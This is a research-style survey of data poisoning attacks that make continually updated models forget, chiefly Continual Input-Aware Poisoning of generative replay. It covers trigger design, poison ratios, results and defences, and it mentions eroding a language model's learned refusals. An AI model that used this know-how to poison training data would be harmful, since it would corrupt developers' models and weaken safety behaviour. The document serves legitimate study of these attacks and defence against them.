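# Poisoning generative models so that they forget as they are updated

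## How updated models forget, and what a poisoner can change

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new pictures, text, sound or other data resembling its training data. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the loss, a measure of error, is low on the training data. Developers often train the finished network again on newer data to add a skill or update its knowledge. Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches with little or no access to the earlier data.

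The persistent problem in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. This can happen without an attacker, whereas in data poisoning someone deliberately corrupts training data so that the model trained on it fails in a way they want. In the attacks described here, the attacker corrupts the data used to update a model so that it forgets how to do a task it could do before, called the target task.

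### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Even a model with a single parameter $w$ can forget. Suppose its loss is $(w-2)^2$ on task A and $(w-6)^2$ on task B. Training on A brings $w$ to 2, where A's loss is zero. Training then continues on B's data alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, subtracts from $w$ a small multiple of the slope of the current loss. If that multiple is 0.25, $w$ goes from 2 to 4, then 5, then 5.5, and on towards 6. B's loss falls from 16 to 4 to 1 to 0.25, while A's loss climbs from 0 to 4 to 9 to 12.25 and ends near 16. Training is working correctly, but A's data no longer enter the loss, so nothing keeps $w$ near 2. If training used equal parts of both tasks' data, $w$ would settle at 4, with a loss of 4 on each task.

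A single parameter forces that compromise, but a network with millions of parameters can often avoid it. For example, B's loss could be $(w+v-6)^2$, where $v$ is a second parameter that task A does not use. Starting from $w=2$ and $v=0$, ordinary training on B moves both parameters equally and stops at $w=4$, $v=2$. B's loss is then zero and A's is 4, although $w=2$, $v=4$ would have made both zero. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives roughly this explanation for real networks. With so many parameters, a good solution for B probably exists close to the solution for A, but ordinary training misses it because it changes the weights that matter for A.

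### The usual protections

The most direct protection is to store some of the old samples and reuse them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, kept a small store of examples from each past task. If a training step would raise the loss on any past task's stored examples, their method replaces it with the nearest step that would not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that they split into 20 tasks, final average accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored examples to 0.654 with 5,120. Storing samples costs money, though, and privacy rules may forbid it.

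Regularisation-based continual learning stores no data. It penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues called their version elastic weight consolidation, and its loss while learning task B is

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2 .$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on B, $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th parameter, $a_i$ is its value at the end of training on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. $F_i$ is the importance of the parameter, and it works like the stiffness of a spring that ties the parameter to its old value. In the notation of *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), it is

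$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probability for the right answer to a small change in that parameter. In the two-parameter example $w$ has a stiff spring and $v$ has none, so training leaves $w$ at 2 and moves $v$ to 4.

How well the penalty works depends on how it is tested. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments, a network with the penalty learned a series of scrambled versions of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with only modest growth in error. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who showed their networks each example once, found much less benefit. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, a network with the penalty reached an average accuracy of 0.55, against 0.53 for an unprotected network and 0.86 for their own method. With five passes over the data, the figures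 were 0.61, 0.43 and 0.89. An attack needs to do little to succeed against a learner that already forgets this much.

The last of the usual protections is generative replay. The learner keeps a generative model of the old data instead of the data itself, and trains on synthetic examples of the earlier tasks along with the new data.

### The generative replay loop

*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) paired two networks. The *solver* does the task, which in the paper's experiments was image classification. The *generator*, or replay generator, produces images that resemble the ones seen so far. The paper used a generative adversarial network as the generator, which learns by competing with a separate network that tries to tell its output from real data.

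1. On the first task, the generator learns to imitate the images and the solver learns to label them. The learner then discards the data.
2. When the second task arrives, the old generator produces synthetic images of the first task, and the old solver labels them.
3. A new generator trains on a mixture of the second task's real images and the synthetic ones, so that it covers both tasks.
4. A new solver trains on the same mixture, with the labels.
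5. The learner discards the second task's data, and the new pair takes the place of the old one when the third task arrives.

For the solver at task $i$, the loss in step 4 is

$$L(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big].$$

The first term is the error on real pairs $(x,y)$ from the current data $D_i$. The second is the disagreement between the new solver and the old one on images $x'$ from the old generator $G_{i-1}$. The ratio $r$ divides the weight between them. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), which studies attacks on such learners, describes one over the number of tasks so far as a typical choice. Under that rule, the weight on generated images grows with each task, from half at the second to nine tenths at the tenth.

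With an unpoisoned generator, the loop works well on simple images. Shin and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each. A solver without replay completely forgot the earlier digits with each new task, while one with generative replay performed almost as well as one that replayed the real old images. They also replaced the generator's output with random noise labelled by the old solver, which did not slow the forgetting. The generated images therefore have to resemble the old data, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality. When they repeated the split experiment on photographs of house numbers, which are harder to imitate, the solver lost some performance even without an attacker.

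Later designs vary the number of generators and what they produce. *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) describes one solver with several generators, only one of which changes in each update. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, give every task its own generator, which produces the label as well as the image. A generator that has learned images and labels together can reproduce a wrong label from the training data at every later update. In the original loop, a wrong label does not automatically return with its image, because the old solver labels each synthetic image afresh.

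### A classifier's memory, or the product itself

In generative replay, the generator makes pictures only to train the classifier, so that the classifier stays accurate on old tasks. Corrupting the generator can therefore make the classifier fail on those tasks.

A generative model can also be the product, as with an image generator or a language model that people use directly. When a developer updates such a model, it may lose earlier abilities, such as drawing a certain kind of object, stating a fact or refusing a dangerous request. There may be no clear sequence of tasks and no replay generator. The attacker corrupts the new data and relies on the same overwriting as in the one-parameter example. An attacker could do this during continual pre-training, in which developers train a language model further on newly collected text with its original next-word objective.

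Developers routinely change a language model's weights several times while producing it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) examines post-training, in which developers adapt an already trained model to new tasks. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a slower cycle, in which practitioners use the output of one generation of models to train the next. Neither paper shows how often a company retrains the model behind its chatbot or image service. Chen and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this, because it trained Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public, on one target task at a time. A company may also train a new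 version from scratch, without reusing the old weights. A product's exposure therefore depends on how its maker updates it, which has to be established case by case.

### What the attacker can reach, know and hide

Attacks of this kind differ in their assumptions about the attacker, and three questions bring most of the differences out.

Attacks differ in which update the attacker can corrupt. Kang and colleagues assume an attacker who tampers with the target task's own data while the model is learning that task. If each task has a separate generator, the attacker has only one chance to poison each. The attacker must do so before the later tasks exist, and so can't tune the poison against them. Liu and Ditzler instead assume that the model has already learned the target task from clean data, and that the attacker adds a small number of malicious samples, 1% for example, to the tasks that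 follow. Carefully checking a task's data while the model learns it would help against the first attack but not the second, because a cleanly learned task stays exposed for as long as updates continue. Access may be cheap where the data come from the open web. Liu and Ditzler cite work by Carlini and others in which poisoning web-scale datasets cost less than 60 dollars.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how a given sample will shift them. Kang and colleagues assume an attacker who has neither the weights nor the replayed images. This attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's classifier and generator and prepares the poison on it, so the attack depends on how well the poison transfers to the victim's models.

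The poisoned samples must sometimes escape detection. Dirty-label poison carries false labels, which an inspector can notice. Clean-label poison keeps its correct labels and hides the corruption in the input. Liu and Ditzler's clean-label attack may change each pixel only within a small fixed bound. The updated model has to pass inspection too. If it does badly on the new task, the developer will look for the cause while the data are still available.

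The one-parameter example shows how an attack can pass that test. Suppose that replay stands in for task A with half the weight, so that the learner minimises the average of $(w-6)^2$ and $(w-g)^2$, where $g$ is the value the replayed data favour. Honest replay has $g=2$, and training ends at $w=4$ with a loss of 4 on each task. If corrupted replay pushes $g$ to 10, training ends at $w=8$. The loss on B is still 4, so a developer who tests only the new task sees nothing unusual, but the loss on A is 36, more than twice the 16 it would reach with no replay at all. These numbers are contrived, and in a real network the attacker has to find data with this effect. Kang and colleagues do this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is planted in training and set off by an input pattern called a trigger. The replay generator fails to reproduce the trigger.

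### Measuring the damage

The standard way to record a continual learner's performance is a table of test accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is an invented run with three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on task 1 | 0.98 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

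*Accuracy on past tasks* is the average of the last row without the current task, here $(0.60+0.75)/2 = 0.675$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's average accuracy includes the current task as well and comes to 0.77. *Backward transfer* compares each past task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. In the example it is $(-0.38-0.22)/2=-0.30$, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. The same name also covers a different sum. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on continual learning for the analysis of malicious code, averages over every pair of an earlier and a later task, which turns the example's $-0.30$ into about $-0.23$. Figures from different papers are not comparable until one knows which formula they used.

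Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, object that such measures mix two effects, because new training can improve an old task as well as damage it. If an update raises the score on one past task by ten points and lowers another by ten, backward transfer is zero even though the model has got worse at the second task. They propose to define forgetting as a loss of consistency between the model's predictions before and after an update. Reporting the target task separately is a cruder remedy, but it is probably enough for judging an attack aimed at one ability.

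The *poison ratio* is the share of an update's training data that the attacker has corrupted, but how it is counted varies. Kang and colleagues report a poison ratio of 25% in their main experiments, which covers only the mislabelled images. Their attack also alters a further 15% of the data that keep their correct labels, so the attacker has changed 40% in total. A low ratio can also understate how much poisoning an attack needs if the attacker must poison every update rather than just one.

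### Attack, accident and model collapse

Updating a model can make it forget a lot even when nobody chose the data to cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured this accidental forgetting in language models of up to 8 billion parameters as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training target. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe drops, while reinforcement learning in most cases did as well or better on the target with little loss elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the training text, because a model that learns from its own current answers changes its behavior less. An attack experiment therefore needs a second run with the same update and no poison, so that only the extra forgetting in the poisoned run is attributed to the attacker.

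Even a large drop in accuracy may overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were still there, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts not repeated in the retraining. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even at the end of the second task. Most of the knowledge had survived, but the model had lost the ability to use it to answer questions. Users see the same failure either way, but for a developer who has noticed it, restoring this ability takes much less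 effort than teaching the facts again. An attack that sharply lowers accuracy could have erased the knowledge or only made the model unable to use it, and only a recovery test would show which had happened.

Model collapse is a different kind of decay. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the decay that occurs when each generation of a generative model trains on data that the previous one produced. The model loses rare cases first. An event with probability one in $M$ has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of $M$, and a model fitted to a sample without it is unlikely to produce it again. In the late stage, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. No attacker picks what disappears, so rare cases are lost first regardless of their value to anyone. Shumailov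 and colleagues say that neither catastrophic forgetting nor data poisoning fully explains the effect, because the setting is fundamentally different. Sanati and colleagues include collapse in their general definition of forgetting, so whether it counts as forgetting depends partly on the definition used.

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) covers theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and other work suggesting that many of the catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training set-ups. Keeping real data helps. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text at each generation, their small language model degraded only slightly. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping some human-made data as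 a simple mitigation.

Generative replay has the same sort of loop, because each new generator trains partly on the previous one's output. Even without poisoning, replay can therefore lose detail over a long sequence. Shin and colleagues saw almost no such loss on MNIST when they trained five solvers in sequence, the first on real data and each later one on its predecessor's replay. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. Keeping real samples would slow the loss, but it helps against a poisoner only if the samples were clean when the learner stored them.

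## Poisoning the replay generator with triggers it cannot reproduce

Continual Input-Aware Poisoning is an attack on classifiers that rely on generative replay. Kang, Shi and Zhang presented it in a 2022 workshop paper, *Continual Poisoning of Generative Models to Promote Catastrophic Forgetting*, and Kang and colleagues published the full version a year later. The attacker corrupts the target task's data while the learner is training on that task, and the damage comes later, through the learner's own replay generator.

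The attack has three aims. Once the learner has moved on to other tasks, the classifier should soon fail on ordinary images from the target task, despite the replay meant to protect it. Until then, its accuracy on the task should look normal. The poison should also survive any defences the learner applies to its data and models. The first two aims are hard to combine, because false information about a task usually hurts accuracy on that task immediately. Kang and colleagues try to achieve both by using a faint pattern in the real images that a classifier can detect but a generator fails to reproduce.

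### How the damage is delayed

In split-MNIST, the learner's first task is to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. An attack on that task is supposed to work as follows.

1. The attacker picks a quarter of the images, adds a trigger to each and gives each a false label. A 0 with a trigger now has the label "1".
2. The classifier trains on the mixture. Every false label comes with a trigger, so the classifier learns to give wrong answers for images with triggers and right answers for the rest. Test images have no triggers, and its accuracy on them looks normal.
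3. The generator trains on the same mixture and learns to produce images with labels. It learns that some images labelled "1" look like 0s, but it loses the triggers.
4. The learner discards the data and starts the next task. The generator now replays 0s labelled "1" with nothing to mark them out.
5. The classifier trains on these pairs and learns false labels for ordinary images.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone later adds the trigger to an image. Here the attacker never alters a test image, and the backdoor serves only to keep the false labels harmless until the generator has removed the triggers.

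The attack would fail if the generator copied its training data perfectly, because the replayed images would still carry their triggers and the classifier would keep answering correctly for ordinary images. The attack needs a generator that is good enough for someone to use but too crude to preserve the triggers. Kang and colleagues call this the trigger-discarding property.

### Why simpler poisons fail

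The obvious alternative is to flip labels without changing the images, but a developer would notice this attack at once. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in split-MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards, compared with about 100% without an attack.

A fixed trigger, such as a white square in the same corner of every poisoned image, solves this problem but creates two others. The generators in the tests reproduced the square easily, so the false labels stayed tied to it. Fixed triggers are also easy to find with Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained classifier for one small pattern that makes it give every image the same label. Neural Cleanse still found and removed the backdoor when the square was moved around the image.

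The generators failed to reproduce triggers that depended on the content of the image, but they could reproduce triggers that varied at random. When Kang and colleagues placed squares, triangles and circles in random colours at random positions, a Wasserstein GAN, a common type of generative adversarial network, reproduced them without trouble and even generated colours and positions between those it had seen. The researchers suggest that a generator of limited capacity needs far more samples to learn how a trigger depends on the image than to learn random variation. They leave the theory for future work, so the evidence for this property comes from experiments with a few generators.

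Another family of attacks computes poison so that its effect on training matches what the attacker wants. These methods require the attacker to know the target before the attack begins, which is impossible here because the later tasks do not exist yet.

### Making a trigger for each image

The triggers come from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, who trained a small network to look at an image and design a trigger for it. If $x$ is the image, $p$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, the altered image is

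$$x' = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Their attacker controls the whole training process and hands the finished classifier to a customer. Kang and colleagues' attacker can change only the data, which is a much weaker position.

Kang and colleagues use one trigger network for each false label. The trigger $B_{y'}(x)$ is designed to get image $x$ classified as $y'$. The poisoned dataset contains three kinds of sample, shown here for a picture of a 0.

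| Sample | Share of data | Trigger on the image | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | 25% | Designed for this image | 1 |
| Cross-trigger | 15% | Designed for a different image | 0 |
| Clean | 60% | None | 0 |

The cross-trigger samples force the classifier to check whether a trigger belongs to the image, so that it doesn't give a false answer whenever it detects any trigger. Nguyen and Tran tested the attack without these samples on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A trigger made for one image then worked on nearly all the others, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor. Its anomaly score was 9.43, and anything above 2 counts as suspicious.

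The trigger network also needs a reason to produce different triggers for different images. The diversity loss supplies it. For two images $x$ and $\hat{x}$ it is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert}{\lVert B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat{x})\rVert}.$$

The diversity loss becomes very large when two different images get nearly the same trigger, so reducing it pushes the triggers apart. When Nguyen and Tran removed this loss but kept the cross-trigger samples, their network gave every image the same trigger. Training then assigned the same altered image both its true label and a false one, and the classifier never got above 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. With both the loss and the cross-trigger samples, their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 94.65% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 99.32% of images with their own triggers. It gave the true label to 88.16%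 of images that carried another image's trigger.

The attacker prepares the poison using surrogate models. At each task, the surrogate classifier starts from its state after the previous task and trains on a mixture of poisoned new data and images from the surrogate replay generators. The classifier and the trigger networks train together, the classifier to reduce its classification error $L_{\text{cl}}$ and the trigger networks to reduce $L_{\text{cl}}+\lambda L_{\text{div}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the diversity term. The attacker then fixes the triggers, generates the poisoned dataset and trains a new surrogate generator on it for the next task. The victim trains its own classifier and generator on the poisoned data.

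Neither of these losses measures forgetting, or whether the generator loses the trigger. Calculating how a small change in the trigger would affect a generator trained on it would take too much computation, and the attacker has no access to the victim's generator anyway. Instead, the attacker optimises the backdoor to work well, using triggers that vary with the image, and hopes that the generator will fail to copy them. If a better generator could copy them, the procedure would not adjust the triggers in response.

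### What happened to accuracy

In the main experiments, each trigger could change 5% of an image's pixels. The replay generator was a conditional Wasserstein GAN, which produces an image for a requested label. The table gives accuracy on past tasks, with blanks where Kang and colleagues don't report a figure.

| Experiment | Mislabelled share | No replay | Clean replay | Poisoned replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
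| split-MNIST | 25% | 0% | | about 25% |
| split-MNIST | 15% | 0% | | 30% |
| split-MNIST | 5% | 0% | | above 70% |
| split-MNIST, mismatched surrogate | 5% | | 90% | 35% |
| split-CIFAR-10 | 25% | near 0% | | near 0% |
| FashionMNIST, then MNIST | 25% | 14% | 66% | 17% |

Split-MNIST and split-CIFAR-10 each divide ten classes into five tasks of two. On split-MNIST, accuracy on every past task stayed high with clean replay but dropped to around 25%, with some fluctuation, when replay was poisoned. Accuracy on each current task still approached 100% under the attack. On split-CIFAR-10, clean replay worked less well, and the attack eliminated its benefit. Kang and colleagues got similar results on a longer sequence of ten two-class tasks with handwritten letters and digits, where clean replay also did not fully prevent forgetting.

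FashionMNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing, and its ten classes shared labels with the ten digits that followed. For example, a T-shirt and a handwritten 0 both counted as class 0. Accuracy on clothing was above 90% before the digits arrived. It fell to 66% with unpoisoned replay, and the attack lowered it by a further 49 percentage points, to 17%. With a variational autoencoder in place of the GAN, accuracy after the attack was 27%, so the effect is not limited to GANs.

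The attack did less damage at lower poison ratios. When the attacker mislabelled 5% of the images and added another 5% as cross-trigger samples, the model in the standard split-MNIST run kept more than 70% accuracy on past tasks. If the attack needs false labels on a quarter of the data, few real attackers could carry it out.

However, when Kang and colleagues repeated the 5% attack with a surrogate classifier whose architecture differed from the victim's, past accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. The attack should have been weaker because the attacker knew less about the victim, but it was much stronger. They take the result as evidence that the attack transfers between architectures. It could equally mean that the victim in this run was a more fragile network, or that results vary a lot from run to run. They don't describe repeated runs, which would distinguish these possibilities. Without them,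 neither 35% nor 70% is a reliable estimate of what the attack can do at a low poison ratio.

### Whether the triggers disappear

Kang and colleagues tested whether generators discard triggers. They first trained two detectors, one for images with a fixed white square and one for images with the image-dependent triggers. Both were 97% accurate. They then trained generators on data with varying shares of triggered images and used the detectors to measure the share of generated images that had triggers. With the white square, this share was close to that in the training data. With image-dependent triggers, it was much lower. When 90% of the training images had triggers, only about 40% of the generated images did. A detector trained on intact triggers may miss damaged ones, so the true survival rate could be higher.

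In the other test, a generator learned from data in which 25% of the images had triggers and false labels. A new classifier then learned from the generated images alone and was tested on real images with triggers. With the fixed square, it misclassified all of them, which means the backdoor had passed through the generator intact. With image-dependent triggers, it misclassified none.

Fixed triggers can behave differently again in newer generators. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They trained Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, on ten classes of photographs. In one experiment, 10% of the training images showed other objects with a fixed trigger added and were falsely captioned "A photo of a garbage truck". They then asked the model for garbage trucks.

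- 54% of the images had the trigger and showed the wrong object.
- 19.4% had the trigger and showed a garbage truck.
- 26.1% had no trigger and showed a garbage truck.
- Only 0.5% had no trigger and showed the wrong object.

Continual Input-Aware Poisoning needs generated images that lose the trigger but keep the false label, and these hardly occurred. At a poison ratio of 1%, most of the images with triggers did show garbage trucks, so the model had kept the trigger and dropped the false label. Pan and colleagues used fixed triggers in this experiment, so it does not show whether a diffusion model would also preserve image-dependent ones. It does show that each kind of generator and trigger has to be tested to see whether the trigger is discarded, and Kang and colleagues tested no diffusion models.

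### Whether false labels explain the forgetting

Suppose that the triggers do vanish and a quarter of the replayed images have false labels. It still does not follow that the classifier will fail. For a replayed 0, the label would be "0" with probability 0.75 and "1" with probability 0.25. If the classifier gives "0" a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

$$-0.75\log q-0.25\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.75$. The classifier becomes less confident, but "0" is still its answer. A network that memorised individual false labels would make more mistakes, but it is hard to see how this alone would bring accuracy down to 25%.

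Kang and colleagues' appendix adds to the puzzle. To count the mislabelled pairs, they trained a separate classifier on clean MNIST and compared its prediction for each replayed image with the generator's label. After the fifth task, the two differed on about 24% of the images, which the researchers describe as not that high. For each of the ten labels, the correct digit was by far the most common. Its share was lowest for images labelled "0", at about 63%, and highest for those labelled "8", at 91%. They give no matching count for a clean generator, so some of the 24% may be ordinary errors unrelated to the attack.

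The pattern of errors is also odd. If the attacker swaps labels only between a task's own two digits, about a quarter of the images labelled "0" should look like 1s, and vice versa. In the appendix, about 1.5% of the images labelled "0" look like 1s, and about 0.1% of those labelled "1" look like 0s. Across all five tasks, such swaps account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points. The other 19 come from images that look like digits from other tasks. A generator trained on 0s and 1s was given no 7s, so if the checking classifier reads one of its images as a 7, the image is probably malformed.

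Kang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't specify whether the false label comes from the task's two digits or from all ten. If it comes from all ten, more of the 24% could be false labels that the generators learned from the poison. But the learner would then receive, for example, images labelled "7" in a task of 0s and 1s, and even a trivial check of the labels would expose the attack.

Research on accidental label errors also suggests that 24% is too little. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, leaving only about 11% of the labels correct. A small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made certain wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed high as long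 as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one. However, they trained on all the data at once, and the label errors did not depend on the individual image, so the result may not carry over fully to a learner under attack.

The second trigger-survival test is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The new classifier learned only from the output of a poisoned generator. If that output had taught it false labels for ordinary images, it should have misclassified many images. Yet its error rate on real images with triggers, as Kang and colleagues define it, was zero. They took this as proof that the backdoor was gone, and it probably was. But the result also implies that the false labels did not visibly harm the classifier when it trained on replayed images alone.

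In their label-flipping experiment, false labels on 25% of the real images pushed accuracy on the current task below 20%, far lower than the calculation above would predict. Their learner may be unusually sensitive to false labels. However, the collapse began only with the second task, when the learner started mixing replayed images with real ones, so something about the mixture seems to matter as well.

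One possible explanation is that the classifier learns to tell replayed images from real ones. During an update, every image of an old class comes from the generator, and every image of a new class is real. The classifier can therefore separate old classes from new ones by detecting traces of the generator, regardless of what the image shows. Test images of old classes are real photographs or handwriting, so the classifier assigns them to new classes.

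Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, found this effect in a learner that was not under attack. The learner recovered synthetic images of old data from the trained classifier itself rather than from a separate generator. They trained it on ten classes from CIFAR-100 and then on another ten, and measured the distances between the average internal representations of each group of images. Real images from the first task were much further from synthetic images of the same classes than from real images of the second task's classes. The network represented whether an image was real more strongly than what it depicted.

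*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) reports the same problem with a modern text-to-image generator whose weights stay fixed. The paper models an image's internal representation as

$$z = z_{\text{sem}}(y)+z_{\text{dom}}(d)+\epsilon ,$$

where the first term depends on the class $y$, the second on whether the image is real or synthetic, and $\epsilon$ is noise. When the second term differs more between real and synthetic images than the first does between classes, the classifier sorts by origin. In the experiments, the learner put most real images from the first nine tasks into the tenth. But if it only had to choose among the classes of the right task, its accuracy stayed high. The old knowledge was largely intact, and the learner failed because it picked the wrong task.

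Poisoning could make the classifier much more likely to use this shortcut. Kang and colleagues note that their poisoned generator tends to turn the triggers into random noise. A classifier can use this noise as a sign that an image belongs to an old task, whether its label is true or false. Real test images from old tasks don't have the noise, so the classifier would assign them to the new task. This would explain why accuracy on past tasks in split-CIFAR-10 fell to about zero, the same as with no replay. If the classifier still chose between the two old classes, it would probably get many images right, since only a quarter of their labels were false.

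The FashionMNIST experiment fits this account less well. Clothing and digits share the same ten labels, so the classifier can't give a shirt a label that belongs only to the digits. Training on distorted clothing may simply make the generator's images too poor to protect old knowledge. When Shin and colleagues replayed random noise, they found that synthetic images protect old knowledge only if they resemble the old data.

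False labels, the shortcut and poor image quality could all contribute. Two fairly easy experiments, neither of which Kang and colleagues report, would help to separate them. The first is to restrict the classifier to the two classes of the right task. Its accuracy should recover if it has been picking the wrong task, but not if it has learned the false labels. The second is to keep the triggers but correct the labels before the generator trains. If accuracy on past tasks still collapses, false labels can't be the main cause.

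Pan and colleagues provide weak evidence from a related case. They trained new classifiers on images generated by poisoned diffusion models and tested them on clean images. Accuracy was between 91% and 97% on one dataset and between 87% and 91% on another, compared with almost 99% or more for classifiers trained on the original poisoned data. One of their triggers subtly warped the image. At a poison ratio of 5% on the first dataset, training on generated images instead of the original poisoned data reduced this trigger's success rate from 99.8% to 3.4%, while accuracy on clean images was 91.9%. However, their poison ratios were far below 25%, and their classifiers never had to learn old and new tasks in sequence.

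### The defences

Kang and colleagues tested one defence against the finished attack, an outlier filter called a ν-SVM, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and discards what lies outside. The setting ν roughly controls the share of data treated as outliers. They applied the filter to the replayed images, using the victim classifier's internal features, with ν at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. It helped a little on split-MNIST, mostly when ν was close to the true poison ratio, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%. On split-CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell almost to zero at all three settings.

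The same filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels. The researchers attribute the difference to the poor quality of the replayed images, which makes the false labels hard to detect. That is plausible, and it also fits the idea that much of the damage lies in the images. If most of the bad samples are distorted and only some are mislabelled, removing the mislabelled ones leaves much of the problem in place.

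The defence experiments don't check the poisoned data as they arrive, which is when the attack is easiest to see. The algorithm's filter examines only replayed images. Yet 25% of the labels in the incoming poisoned data are false, and the original digits remain recognisable under the triggers. Someone who looked at 20 random samples would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one false label, or 64% at a 5% poison ratio. The attack is stealthy in that accuracy on the current task stays normal, but a person could detect it by comparing the images with their labels, although such checks become expensive when the dataset is large or needs an expert to label it.

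Kang and colleagues also argue that the attack would defeat Neural Cleanse, but they report no test of it. Neural Cleanse looks for a single pattern that works on every image, and a trigger that works on only one image leaves no such pattern. They cite Nguyen and Tran, whose backdoors Neural Cleanse failed to detect. The argument is reasonable, but Nguyen and Tran controlled the victim's training and could make sure that the classifier learned to reject mismatched triggers. In Kang and colleagues' attack, the victim trains its own classifier on the poisoned data, and the classifier may learn this less reliably. Neural Cleanse did catch a backdoor that responded to many mismatched triggers, with a score of 9.43.

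Because the attack is stealthy, the classifier is still accurate on images without triggers immediately after the target task. A learner could save that classifier and use it to relabel the replayed images, as Shin and colleagues' original replay loop does, but the paper does not test this defence. If the generator has removed the triggers, the saved classifier should label most recognisable images correctly. If some triggers survive, it will mislabel those images, but the triggers will still keep the false labels from affecting ordinary images. Relabelling would not repair distorted images, so it would also help test how much harm the labels do.

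Methods that reduce the real-versus-synthetic shortcut might help with the distortion. Smith and colleagues exclude synthetic images from the loss that teaches the new classes, so the learner gains less from distinguishing real images from synthetic ones. The method in the 2026 paper on the shortcut generates synthetic images of the new classes as well as the old ones, compares those of the new classes with real images of the same classes, and suppresses the directions in which the two differ. It assumes that the generator leaves similar traces on every class, which is more likely for one fixed generator than for a series of generators, each poisoned separately. Neither method was designed to resist an attacker, and nobody appears to have tested either on poisoned replay.

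There also seems to be no published replication of Continual Input-Aware Poisoning as of October 2026, nor a defence designed for it. Later work has mostly studied other ways to interfere with a learner's memory. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) consider an insider who can't alter any image, label or weight and only chooses which stored samples the learner replays. The insider replays some classes more often and others less, but keeps the mix close enough to normal to pass an audit of the logs. This still lowered final accuracy and increased forgetting across several image datasets and replay methods. An insider who controls which classes a replay generator produces could try a similar attack, but Sharshar and colleagues tested only learners that store real samples.

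## Inserting corrupted samples into later tasks

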